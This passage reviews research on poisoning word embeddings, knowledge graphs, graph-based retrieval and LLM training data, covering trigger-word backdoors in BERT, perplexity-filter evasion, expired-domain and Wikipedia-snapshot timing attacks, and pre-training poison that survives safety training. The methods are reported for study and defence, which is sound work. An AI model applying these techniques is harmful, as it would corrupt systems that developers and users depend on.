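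Many of the most influential articles contained "hers" or dealt with astronomy, because rare words move furthest when the corpus changes. This also makes rare words the easiest targets for an attacker. A few documents can shift two or three of them enough to change the average for the whole test, so the reversal at 0.07 per cent is partly due to a weakness in the test, as Brunet and colleagues acknowledge.

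### A formula that stands in for closeness

Schuster and colleagues considered an attacker who can only add text, in sequences of up to 11 words, because anyone can post a tweet or edit Wikipedia but a stranger usually can't delete articles from a newspaper's archive. The attacker needs to predict how each addition will affect the vectors, and training an embedding to test each one would take far too long. The researchers instead used a formula that the attacker can calculate from the co-occurrence counts alone.

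The formula starts with an adjusted count for each pair of words:

M(u, v) = max(0, log C(u, v) − B(u) − B(v))

C(u, v) is the number of times u and v appear near each other, weighted by distance, and B is an allowance for how common each word is. The estimated closeness of the two words is then

½ × M(u, v) / N(u, v) + ½ × cos(M(u), M(v))

where M(u) is the whole row of adjusted counts for the word u, and N(u, v) scales the fraction so that it lies between 0 and 1. In words: take the logarithm of how often the two words appear together, subtract an allowance for how common they are, treat a negative result as zero, and scale it. Then work out how similar the two words' lists of neighbours are. The estimate is the average of these two numbers.

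Earlier formulas had used only direct co-occurrence, which misses the similarity between words like "horrible" and "terrible". In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, "terrible" is among the three nearest words to "horrible", but it ranks 3,675th by adjusted co-occurrence.

Across 250,000 pairs of words, the combined formula had a correlation of 0.56 with closeness in GloVe. For word2vec's skip-gram, which doesn't add its two sets of vectors together, the part of the formula about shared neighbours worked better alone, with a correlation of 0.47. These are mediocre predictions, but the attack depends on whether raising the estimate moves the vectors closer after retraining. In the experiments it did, roughly in proportion.

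### From counts to text

The attacker picks a word s to move, a list of words to bring it near and, if wanted, a list to keep it away from. The objective is

(sum of closeness to the wanted words − sum of closeness to the unwanted words) / number of words in both lists

One kind of attacker maximizes this with a fixed amount of text. Another looks for the least text that will make s the nearest neighbour of a chosen word, and adds a safety margin because the formula is only an estimate.

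To illustrate the search with raw counts, suppose an attacker wants the made-up word "zorvex" to become a neighbour of "iOS".

| | app | phone | bread | hello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "iOS" | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| "zorvex" before the attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "zorvex" after the attack | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Before the attack the two rows have no neighbour in common, so their cosine is 0. The search then runs as follows:

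1. Try adding 1 to each of zorvex's counts in turn. Adding it under "app" raises the cosine to 0.57, under "phone" to 0.42, and under "bread" not at all. Keep the addition to "app".
2. Try again from there. A second "app" would raise the cosine to 0.72, but a first "phone" raises it to 0.81, so keep "phone".
3. Continue until the cosine is high enough or the budget runs out.

When the row reaches (8, 6, 0, 1), the dot product is 64 + 36 = 100 and the lengths are 10 and √101, so the cosine is 100/(10 × 10.05) = 0.995. "Zorvex" and "iOS" have still never appeared together. The second half of the additions raises the cosine only slightly, since it is already 0.98 at (4, 3, 0, 1). These diminishing returns are one reason a greedy search, which always takes the best next step and never goes back, does well here.

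The real search uses the adjusted counts and evaluates the whole vocabulary at every step. It divides the gain from each addition by the amount of text needed. It tries large additions as well as small ones, because a small addition often leaves an adjusted count at zero, which would make a useful word look useless. The search took three and a half minutes on average with one graphics card.

The attacker then has to turn the counts into text. In the example, each pair of adjacent words adds 1 to the count, so eight short phrases are enough: "app zorvex phone" six times and "app zorvex" twice. The real program puts five words on each side of the attacker's word and arranges them so that the distance weights add up to the planned counts. If the attack also uses direct co-occurrence, the program adds two-word lines containing only s and the target. Most of the surrounding words appear only a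 few times in the added text, so their vectors hardly change.

After that the attacker waits. Nothing happens until somebody trains an embedding on the altered corpus.

### Results for 100 pairs of words

Schuster and colleagues drew 100 random pairs from the 100,000 most common words in Wikipedia and tried to make the first word of each pair a close neighbour of the second. They added the sequences for all the pairs to a copy of the full English Wikipedia text and retrained the embeddings. A rank of 1 means the attacker's word is the nearest neighbour of its target.

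| Embedding | Sequences allowed per pair | Median rank before | Median rank after | Pairs in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1,250 | 192,073 | 2 | 72 |
| Word2vec, skip-gram | 1,250 | 182,550 | 37 | 35 |
| Word2vec, skip-gram | 2,500 | 182,550 | 10 | 49 |
| Word2vec, continuous bag-of-words | 1,250 | 219,691 | 204 | 25 |
| Word2vec, continuous bag-of-words | 2,500 | 219,691 | 26 | 35 |

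The vocabulary had 400,000 words, and about half of them lay between the two words of a typical pair before the attack. The budget of 1,250 sequences per pair came to fewer than 14,000 words of text. Longer vectors did not protect GloVe. With 300 numbers per word instead of 100, the attack put 87 pairs in the top ten.

Repeatedly writing the two words side by side worked fairly well against GloVe, where it put 61 pairs in the top ten, but it put only 7 there against skip-gram. An attacker who wants to affect both kinds of embedding must also copy the target's neighbours.

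The attacker doesn't need the victim's whole corpus. An attacker who planned the additions using a random tenth of Wikipedia's articles, then scaled up those additions, got 79 pairs into GloVe's top ten. That is slightly better than with the full text, presumably by chance. The attack also worked when the victim trained on Wikipedia and other web pages but the attacker had only the Wikipedia part.

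Guessing the wrong algorithm weakened the attack more. Additions planned on a sample with skip-gram got 11 pairs into GloVe's top ten, and additions planned with GloVe got 19 into skip-gram's. The median ranks were still between 100 and 200, far closer than where the words started but not close enough for most practical purposes.

### Résumés, company names and translations

Moving a word's vector does harm only if a program uses the vector, such as a search engine that adds each query word's nearest neighbours to the search. Search engines usually give rare words extra weight, so an attacker can benefit from inventing a word. An applicant could put a meaningless string, disguised as a Skype name, in a résumé and poison the corpus so that the string becomes the nearest neighbour of "iOS".

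Schuster and colleagues tried this with about 2,000 real résumés from a cybersecurity mailing list, 700 job titles as queries and 18 target words such as "Python", "cyber" and "devops". With GloVe, the attack added an average of 661 sequences and made the invented string the nearest neighbour of 17 of the 18 words. With a lower safety margin, it needed only 211 sequences but succeeded for 11 words. With skip-gram, it succeeded for 7.

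Where the string did become the nearest neighbour and the engine added one neighbour per query word, the attacker's résumé rose from a median rank of 88 to 1 for single-word searches and from 103 to 6 for full job titles. Adding five neighbours per word weakened the effect a little, and the résumés then ranked 10th and 14th. A cruder cheat, adding a real related word such as "Android" for "iOS", left the résumé about two and a half times further down the list. It also means claiming a skill the applicant may not have.

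All the résumés in this experiment already contained the word the attacker targeted. The result therefore shows that a candidate who mentions iOS can be moved ahead of others in the ranking. It doesn't show how high an applicant with no relevant experience would rank, although the mechanism would probably help them too.

Another experiment attacked programs that find the names of companies, places and people in social media posts. The programs used an embedding trained on about 45 million English tweets. To hide a company, the attacker moved its name in the embedding away from similar companies and towards common place names, adding at most half as many occurrences of the name as the tweets already contained. One program normally recognised 12 of about 65 unfamiliar company names and mistook 4 for places. After the attack, it recognised 6 and mistook 19 for places. A simpler program that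 used only the embedding recognised 5 before the attack and 1 after it, when it mistook 22 for places.

The attack can also make a new company more visible. The researchers invented the name "evilcorporation" and moved its vector towards those of well-known companies, then gave that vector to the real company names in the test so that spelling could not influence the result. The first program recognised 7 of the names when it treated them as unknown words, 13 after 250 added sequences and 25 after 2,500. The programs' overall accuracy changed little in either experiment, so routine testing would not reveal the attack.

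The numbers are small because the programs performed poorly to begin with, but the direction of the change is clear. The attacker needed no knowledge of either program, and one change to the embedding affected both.

Poisoned English text can also affect translation into other languages. A simple translation dictionary can be built by training an embedding for each language and rotating one until a few thousand known translations line up. The dictionary then translates any other word as its nearest neighbour in the other language. If poisoned text moves an invented English word next to "cat" in the English embedding, the dictionary should translate it as "gato", even though the Spanish text is unchanged. In a test with 50 target words, counting only the cases that each dictionary translated correctly, the attack succeeded in 72 per cent for Spanish, 58 per cent for Italian and 51 per cent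 for German. The Spanish dictionary was also the most accurate of the three.

### Why filtering out gibberish failed

A line of eleven unrelated words doesn't look like a sentence, so a developer could try to filter out the attacker's lines by perplexity, a score that is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. Using GPT-2 to score the corpus, a filter that removed 80 per cent of the attacker's lines also removed 20 per cent of the real tweets.

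A defender might accept that, but Schuster and colleagues then changed the attack. In one version they put "and" between the words, which makes a list look more natural. In another they built each line from two five-word phrases that already occurred in real tweets, with the attacker's word between them. Neither version required knowing which language model the defender used.

They tested these against a filter that discarded the less probable half of a corpus of 2 million tweets. The attack used skip-gram and was meant to make an invented word the nearest neighbour of each of 20 common words.

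| How the attacker wrote the lines | Median rank without the filter | Median rank with the filter | Share of real text lost if the filter removes 80% of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 1 | Usually missing from the vocabulary | 20% |
| "And" in every second place, starting next to the attacker's word | 2 | 56 | 66% |
| Phrases from real tweets | 1 | 2 | 70% |

The filter stopped the undisguised attack. So few of its lines survived that most of the invented words no longer appeared often enough to get a vector. But the lines made of real phrases were about as probable as ordinary tweets, so no threshold could separate the two, and the defender would have had to throw away most of the corpus to remove them.

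Tweets are a hard case for this defence because many are barely sentences. A filter might do better on Wikipedia, where the real text is more regular, but the experiment did not test this. GPT-2's training data also came from the public web, so an attacker could in principle poison the filter too.

Counting words doesn't help a defender much either. New words appear on Twitter all the time, and 250 occurrences would make a word only about the 50,000th most common in the corpus of tweets. In the résumé attack, the added text increased the count of a target word by at most 13 per cent. A defender could look for an unusual number of lines that contain the same two words side by side, but the attacker can leave those lines out. Without them, the attack on GloVe still put 63 of the 100 pairs in the top ten.

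### What the attack requires

The attack works only if the victim trains a new embedding after the attacker has changed the corpus. A developer who keeps using old vectors is safe from later edits, but not from anything already in the corpus when those vectors were trained.

The added text also has to survive until then. Schuster and colleagues inserted lines only into their own copy of the corpus and did not try to get them past Wikipedia's editors or Twitter's moderators. They assume large public sources are weakly monitored. This is plausible for Twitter, where an account can post hundreds of odd messages without anyone caring, but Wikipedia's volunteers would probably delete a thousand lines of nonsense if they noticed them. An attacker would have to spread the lines over many articles or time the edits carefully.

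An attacker who can delete text as well as add it gains almost nothing over one who can only add it. The researchers compared attacks with and without deletion on three word pairs from the slogans in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*: "war" and "peace", "freedom" and "slavery", and "ignorance" and "strength". For each pair, the estimated closeness of the two words differed by less than 0.003 between the attacks.

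The amount of text the attack needs depends on the word. An invented word has no existing contexts in the corpus, so a few hundred short lines can determine its meaning completely. A common word already has thousands of real contexts that the new ones must outweigh. With the 1,250 lines the benchmark allowed for each pair, the attack still failed to reach the top ten for 28 of the pairs in GloVe. This agrees with what Brunet and colleagues found about rare words. Names of new products, companies and people are therefore more vulnerable than ordinary words.

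The attack's largest limit is that it targets embeddings with one fixed vector per word. A contextual model computes a word's vector from the surrounding text, so the attacker has no single vector to move. Even measuring associations in such a model requires a different test, and *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes one that places the words in template sentences.

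The experiment with company names is weak evidence that a clean contextual embedding is not enough to protect a system that also uses a poisoned one. The better of the two programs also had a contextual embedding, which the attacker had not touched, and access to the spelling of each word, but it no longer recognised half of the company names it had found before. Whether an attacker could poison the contextual model itself is a separate question, because its training doesn't reduce to a table of counts and the formula for closeness doesn't apply. Researchers who poison large language models have had to use other methods.

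## False facts in knowledge graphs and tampered embedding files, 2019 to 2021

An attacker who edits a corpus changes word vectors only indirectly, through co-occurrence counts. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers studied two other ways to corrupt vectors. In one, the attacker adds false facts to a database from which software learns vectors for people, places and products. In the other, the attacker edits a finished model file and offers it for download.

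### How TransE represents a fact

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Albert Einstein, profession, scientist). Large graphs always have gaps, so developers train a knowledge graph embedding, which gives every entity and relation a vector, and use the vectors to predict the missing facts.

TransE, a method from 2013, treats a relation as a step from one point to another. The head's vector plus the relation's vector should land near the tail's vector, and the distance

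d = ‖h + r − t‖

measures how far it misses. During training, the algorithm makes false triples by swapping in a different head or tail, then adjusts the vectors so that true triples have smaller distances than false ones. To complete (Albert Einstein, profession, ?), the software tries every entity as the tail and ranks them by distance.

Suppose Ann has the vector (1, 0), the relation "employer" has (0, 1), and her real employer, Acme, has (1, 1). Ann plus "employer" is (1, 1), so the distance to Acme is 0. A rival company, Bolt, has the vector (2, 1), which is at a distance of 1, so Acme ranks first. An attacker then adds false triples about Ann, and retraining pulls her vector to (2, 0). If the other vectors stay where they are, the distance to Acme rises to 1 and the distance to Bolt falls to 0, so the software predicts that Ann works for Bolt.

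### Choosing which facts to add or delete

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, worked out which edits would move an entity furthest in the wanted direction. They left the relations alone. Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, had over 30 million entities but only 1,345 types of relation, so each relation appeared in far too many facts for a few edits to shift its vector. Their attack on an entity has three steps:

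1. Find the direction in which moving the entity would make the target fact less plausible fastest.
2. Score the possible edits. A fact is worth deleting if it fits the entity's present position but not the new one, because it holds the entity in place. A fact is worth adding if it fits the new position but not the present one.
3. Make the edits with the highest scores and wait for the victim to retrain.

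In the example, (Ann, employer, Bolt) would be a good triple to add, because its distance is 1 at Ann's old position and 0 at her new one.

The researchers attacked 100 facts in each of two standard test graphs, FB15k (from Freebase) and WN18 (from a database of English words). The table shows how often TransE still ranked the correct entity among its top ten.

| Graph | Edits per target fact | No attack | Random edits | Chosen edits |
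|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18 | 1 deletion | 70% | 71% | 26% |
| WN18 | 6 additions | 70% | 68% | 53% |
| FB15k | 4 deletions | 49% | 54% | 37% |
| FB15k | 8 additions | 49% | 46% | 42% |

The usual ranking score for such models is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct entity's rank. A single deletion on WN18 lowered it from 0.39 to 0.11. The attack works better on WN18 because its entities have fewer facts, so each fact matters more. On FB15k, the score was 0.24 after eight carefully chosen additions, the same as after random additions.

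Zhang and colleagues also tried editing facts about the target's neighbours, which someone checking only the target's own facts would miss. Most of the effect faded before it reached the target. Twenty such additions per target on WN18 lowered the top-ten share only from 70 to 67 per cent.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) allowed the attacker one edit per target. The attacker finds the existing fact with the most influence on the prediction, then either deletes it or adds a copy in which the least similar entity available replaces one of the originals. Like Brunet and colleagues with newspaper articles, they estimated the influence instead of retraining the model each time. One of their methods compares the vectors of two facts. Another compares how the two facts would change the model during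 training, and a third, the influence function, takes more computation and statistically estimates what would happen if a fact were missing. Comparing vectors worked as well as the influence function on most models.

The model had ranked all 100 target facts first, so the mean reciprocal rank started at 1. On a revised version of WN18, one deletion lowered it to 0.25 for DistMult, a model that multiplies vectors instead of adding them. Deleting a random fact about the same entities lowered it only to 0.87. TransE fell to 0.56, about the same as the 0.54 that Zhang and colleagues' method achieved in this test. Additions were much weaker again. The best one left DistMult at 0.89, and no chosen addition hurt TransE more than a random one did.

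The results on a revised FB15k overstate the attack's effect. DistMult's score fell to 0.56 after a chosen fact was deleted, but it also fell to 0.68 after one random fact was deleted from anywhere in the graph. A random deletion should have almost no effect, so most of the fall probably comes from retraining the model and testing it only on facts that had happened to rank first.

In a companion paper, *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (2021), Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues made additions more useful by using them to promote decoys. Embeddings learn that some relations are symmetric. To hide the fact that Ann is Joe's business partner, for instance, an attacker could add the triple (Pat, business partner, Ann). The model then gives a higher score to the decoy (Ann, business partner, Pat), which can push Joe down the ranking. Attacks based on symmetry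 worked on all four models and both graphs in the study.

### Who can write to a knowledge graph

Bhardwaj and colleagues, citing a 2019 article on industrial knowledge graphs, name Google, Microsoft, Facebook and eBay among the companies whose products rely on such models, and add that healthcare and finance increasingly use them. In their example, a bank predicts whether two people are committing fraud together, and an attacker hides the link by adding or deleting one triple. Neither team attacked a company's live system.

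Some graphs let the public contribute directly, as Freebase did and Wikidata still does. Other graphs are built by programs that extract facts from web pages, so a false sentence on a page can become a false triple. Deleting facts is harder because many real graphs require extra permissions to change or remove them, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *RAG Safety*. A stranger is therefore least likely to be able to carry out the most damaging attacks in these experiments. Bhardwaj and colleagues also gave the attacker access to the trained vectors, which a company would normally keep private, although anyone can train similar vectors on a public graph.

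Bhardwaj and colleagues suggested three defences but tested none of them: training models on attacked graphs, combining several models that each learn from part of the graph, and developing certificates like those for word swaps. The second makes sense because one fact would then influence only some of the models.

### Replacing a trigger word's vector

An attacker can tamper with a model by editing its file, without influencing its training data. Developers who download a language model such as BERT usually fine-tune it, or train it further on their own task. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted a backdoor in the downloaded file that was meant to survive fine-tuning, using rare strings such as "cf" and "mn" as triggers.

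The attack begins with a step called embedding surgery. To make a classifier label any review containing "cf" as positive, the attacker finds ten words that strongly indicate a positive review and replaces the vector for "cf" with the average of their vectors. Since "cf" hardly ever occurs in the victim's data, fine-tuning barely changes its vector.

The attacker then trains the whole model on texts that contain the trigger. Ordinary training of this kind can conflict with the victim's fine-tuning, which may undo the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore minimised

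L + λ × max(0, −g · g′)

where L is the error on triggered texts, g is the gradient of that error (the direction in which it rises fastest), and g′ is the gradient of the error on the victim's task. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, and each step of fine-tuning would damage the backdoor. The second term penalises this, and λ sets how heavily.

After normal fine-tuning on sentences from film reviews, the model labelled every negative sentence as positive when one trigger word was added. Its accuracy on clean sentences was 92.3 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent for an untampered model. The attack also worked when the attacker had only reviews from other websites to practise on. Company names could also be triggers, so a firm could in principle make a classifier treat every mention of its name as praise.

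A filter for offensive language was equally vulnerable, and triggers got all the offensive messages past it. A spam filter was less vulnerable, perhaps because repeated mentions of drugs and easy money are hard to outweigh. With 30 trigger words in each email, the attack got 58 per cent of the spam through.

### When one changed vector is enough

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, changed nothing in the model except the trigger's vector. Their program adjusts the vector step by step, rather than averaging positive words, until texts containing the trigger get the label the attacker wants. It also keeps the vector at its original length so that it doesn't stand out. A text without the trigger gets exactly the same answer as before.

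The attacker doesn't need examples of the victim's task. Yang and colleagues used ordinary Wikipedia text with the trigger inserted and achieved attack success rates of 98.6 to 100 per cent on three collections of reviews, while accuracy on clean reviews fell by at most 0.03 percentage points. When they retrained a whole model on the same kind of text, its accuracy on one of these collections dropped to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. They also planted five triggers in one model, each producing a different rating from very negative to very positive.

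The table compares the two attacks on the same film-review task. In both, the attacker has the victim's training data. "Aggressive" fine-tuning uses larger steps and smaller batches of examples.

| Attack | Fine-tuning afterwards | Success on triggered texts | Accuracy on clean texts | Accuracy of an untampered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues, full attack | Normal | 100% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
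| Kurita and colleagues, full attack | Aggressive | 63.1% | 90.7% | 90.9% |
| Kurita and colleagues, surgery only | Aggressive | 38.6% | 91.6% | 90.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | None | 100% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Normal | 100% | 92.4% | 92.7% |

Normal fine-tuning removed neither backdoor. Aggressive fine-tuning weakened the first attack considerably, but it also lowered the untampered model's accuracy by two points. Yang and colleagues report no comparable test of their attack, so their single vector might be less durable than it appears in the table.

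### Checking a downloaded file

Kurita and colleagues recommend checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. A checksum can show that a download matches what the publisher released, but it can't reveal a backdoor that the publisher planted.

They also tested a way to find triggers. The developer inserts each vocabulary word into sample texts, one at a time, and looks for rare words that change an unusual number of answers. The triggers stood out clearly in the film-review model and the offensive-language filter, but less clearly in the spam filter, where the attack was weaker. Yang and colleagues recommend much the same check against their own attack but give no results for it.

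This search is practical for single words. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so trying each one in 100 texts takes 3 million classifications. Trying every pair would take about 45 billion. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) exploits this limit by using combinations of words as triggers. It also places the backdoor in the model's first layers, where normal fine-tuning does less to remove it than in later layers.

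### Graphs that supply facts to language models

Retrieval-augmented generation can also draw on a knowledge graph, where false triples can cause wrong answers without any retraining. Zhao and colleagues added at most 20 triples per question to graphs that averaged more than 4,000 triples. The attacker knew the question but not the correct answer, and used only entities and relations already in the graph. For example, a false link from Manchester to England can lead the system to answer "United Kingdom" when asked where the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot.

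They tested four systems on a standard set of questions. The F1 score of one system, RoG, fell from 70 to 38, while GCR's fell only from 71 to 64. Both use a language model trained on knowledge graphs, but GCR has a separate general-purpose model choose the final answer, which may explain why its score fell less. The systems retrieved at least one false triple for over 90 per cent of the attacked questions, so the difference depended mainly on how the language model used what was retrieved.

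In GraphRAG, a language model builds the graph by extracting entities and relations from documents. Liang, Wang and colleagues found in *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) that this gives some protection against documents that simply state a wrong answer. On one set of questions, the attack's success rate fell from 88 per cent with ordinary document retrieval to 58 per cent with GraphRAG. The extraction step drops some of the false text, and the search favours entities with many connections, which a newly invented claim lacks.

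The researchers then designed an attack for graphs. For example, questions about how to detect and stop the computer worm Stuxnet both depend on which technique it uses. The attacker writes that Stuxnet has switched to another technique, gives a recent date and a reason for the change, and adds further claims to give the new technique more connections in the graph. This attack succeeded up to 98 per cent of the time. Rewording the question lowered the success rate by at most 3 percentage points, and letting the model use its own knowledge lowered it by at most 6. *KEPo* (2026) also presents false claims as updates to older knowledge.

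A later test raises doubts about how well the attack on shared relations works on other material. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) compared it with ordinary false text in a system that answers questions about building rules. Poisoning relations succeeded for 22 of 150 targets, and ordinary false text for 33. The gap is too small to show that poisoning relations is less effective, but the result doesn't suggest that it is more effective. Nearly every poisoned test record cited at least one planted passage, but only about half of the answers were disrupted.

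An attacker who can alter existing documents may need to change very little text. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), changes to less than 0.05 per cent of a corpus cut the accuracy of a GraphRAG system from 95 to 50 per cent, and the edits evaded the defences tested. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) covers AI agents that look up facts in a graph with exact database queries. They don't compare vectors, so a defence that looks for suspicious embeddings would have nothing to inspect.

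## Poisoning the text that large language models train on, 2021 onwards

Schuster and colleagues added lines to a private copy of Wikipedia, so their attack on word embeddings did not show how an outsider could get text into a corpus that developers actually use. Researchers who attacked larger models mostly did not show this either. By 2021 some had planted backdoors by corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data, but they assumed that an attacker could already alter that data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how an attacker could do so and what it would cost.

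### How a web page ends up in a training set

A developer who needs a trillion tokens of text can run a crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, or download an existing collection. Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, both publish regular snapshots of their content. Other collections contain only web addresses, because storing the content would be expensive and might breach copyright or privacy rules. Each user has to fetch the content from those addresses.

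The developer then usually removes duplicates and uses automatic rules to discard toxic or badly written pages. Nobody can check the rest by hand. An outsider can add text by editing Wikipedia, posting on a forum such as Reddit or publishing a website, but normally can't be sure that a crawler will collect it. Carlini and colleagues found one way around that uncertainty for lists of addresses and another for snapshots.

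### Buying expired domains

The owner of a web domain rents the name and loses it if they don't pay the renewal fee. Anyone can then buy the domain and put new content at the old addresses. If a dataset's list of web addresses includes one of these, everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the new owner's content. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who uses it later see different content.

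The ten datasets studied were all lists of images, most with captions. An attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of each for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of the domains hosting their images had expired. But even on the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, 0.1 per cent of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

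The researchers bought six domains from each dataset to see whether anyone still downloaded it. They logged the requests and answered each with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each target they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and a model trained on the result gave the chosen picture the wrong label in 60 per cent of cases.

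A text-only chatbot doesn't learn from captioned images, but a text collection distributed as a list of web addresses would have the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues also checked two datasets for signs that somebody had already used the trick. They found one domain that returned different images under a new owner, who was only showing advertisements. Their copies of LAION-400M dated from 2021 and 2022, so the search can't rule out later attacks.

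### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

Wikipedia matters more for language models, and supplied over 75 per cent of the words in BERT's training set. It forbids crawlers on the live site, so developers use snapshots, which the English edition made on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is in place when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even after a volunteer removes it from the live page.

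The program copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace over nearly a day, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a particular one:

next copy ≈ start of next snapshot + (last copy − start of last snapshot)

Wikipedia publishes the starting times of its snapshots, and an attacker can work out roughly when the last one copied an article by checking which edits it includes. If that snapshot began at midnight and reached the article at 14:20, one that begins at 01:00 should reach it at about 15:20. Allowing for errors in both steps, Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could predict the time of copying to within an hour on average. About 32 per cent of reversions took longer than an hour.

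They estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. The figure is well below 32 per cent because they counted any edit that might have come too late as a failure, and assumed the latest possible copying time when calculating whether a volunteer would have reverted it. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent.

The researchers made no edits, so nobody knows how well the plan would work. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals, which would almost certainly stop an attack on 6.5 per cent of the encyclopaedia. But an attacker who cares about one subject would need to edit far fewer articles, and could try again at the next snapshot.

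### The belief that size protects a model

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used this estimate in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* to decide how strong an attacker to consider. Wikipedia made up 4.3 per cent of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, so they calculated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27 per cent of that data through Wikipedia alone. They assumed an attacker who could poison 0.1 per cent.

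Most researchers measured poison as a share of the training data, which implied that larger models should be safer. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 tokens of training text for every parameter. A model with 600 million parameters therefore needs 12 billion tokens, and 0.1 per cent of them is 12 million. A model with 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens, and 0.1 per cent of them is 11 billion. Few attackers could write that much text, let alone get it past the filters.

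However, larger models also learn more from each example, so they might need less poison, which could offset any dilution from the extra clean text. Zhang and colleagues could not separate the two effects because they trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent meant the same amount of poisoned text each time.

### 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount of text. They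 repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger. They compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

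With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The third column of the table gives this as a share of each model's training text. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if success depended on this share and 250 were just enough for the smallest model.

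| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for the same share as in the smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

The same 250 documents were enough to backdoor both the smallest model and the largest, which trained on almost 22 times as much text. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

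One likely explanation is that the clean text doesn't contradict the poison. If the trigger appears only in the poisoned text, another hundred billion tokens of news and recipes give the model no evidence about what should follow it. Hillel and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why honest ratings failed to dilute an attacker's thumbs-up clicks. If this is right, the result may not apply to false claims about subjects that many other pages describe correctly.

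Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. A similar-looking phrase did not activate the backdoor. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot, Llama 3.1, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They repeated this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service, where the customer supplies the data.

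The study doesn't show that 250 web pages can corrupt a chatbot that people use. The largest model was small by commercial standards. The number of poisoned documents needed was "near-constant" over about a 20-fold range of clean data, but the largest training sets run to trillions of tokens. Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour to teach a model, and nobody knows whether a subtler one would need more documents. The researchers also didn't have to get their documents past a crawler and a developer's filters.

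They also stopped before the stage at which a developer turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Extra training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Safety training might also weaken a backdoor.

### Whether the poison survives safety training

Safety training comes after pre-training, the main run on web text, and uses example conversations and people's preferences between answers. Zhang and colleagues put models of up to 7 billion parameters through both stages but poisoned only the pre-training data.

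The researchers wrote the poison as imaginary conversations between a user and a chatbot. Companies mark the turns of a conversation in different ways, and an attacker wouldn't know which format the victim would use, so they copied the formats of five other models. They tried four attacks, and in each the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training text.

| What the attacker wanted | Trigger | Result after safety training |
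|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers |
| Revealing the text of the prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

In one case the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model claimed, after safety training, that Texas was slightly smaller than California. This type of attack is the most worrying of the four because it needs no trigger, so it affects everyone who asks about the subject. The researchers tested it on 50 comparisons of products and 50 of facts. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative, which is a weaker test than checking whether the model writes that answer unprompted.

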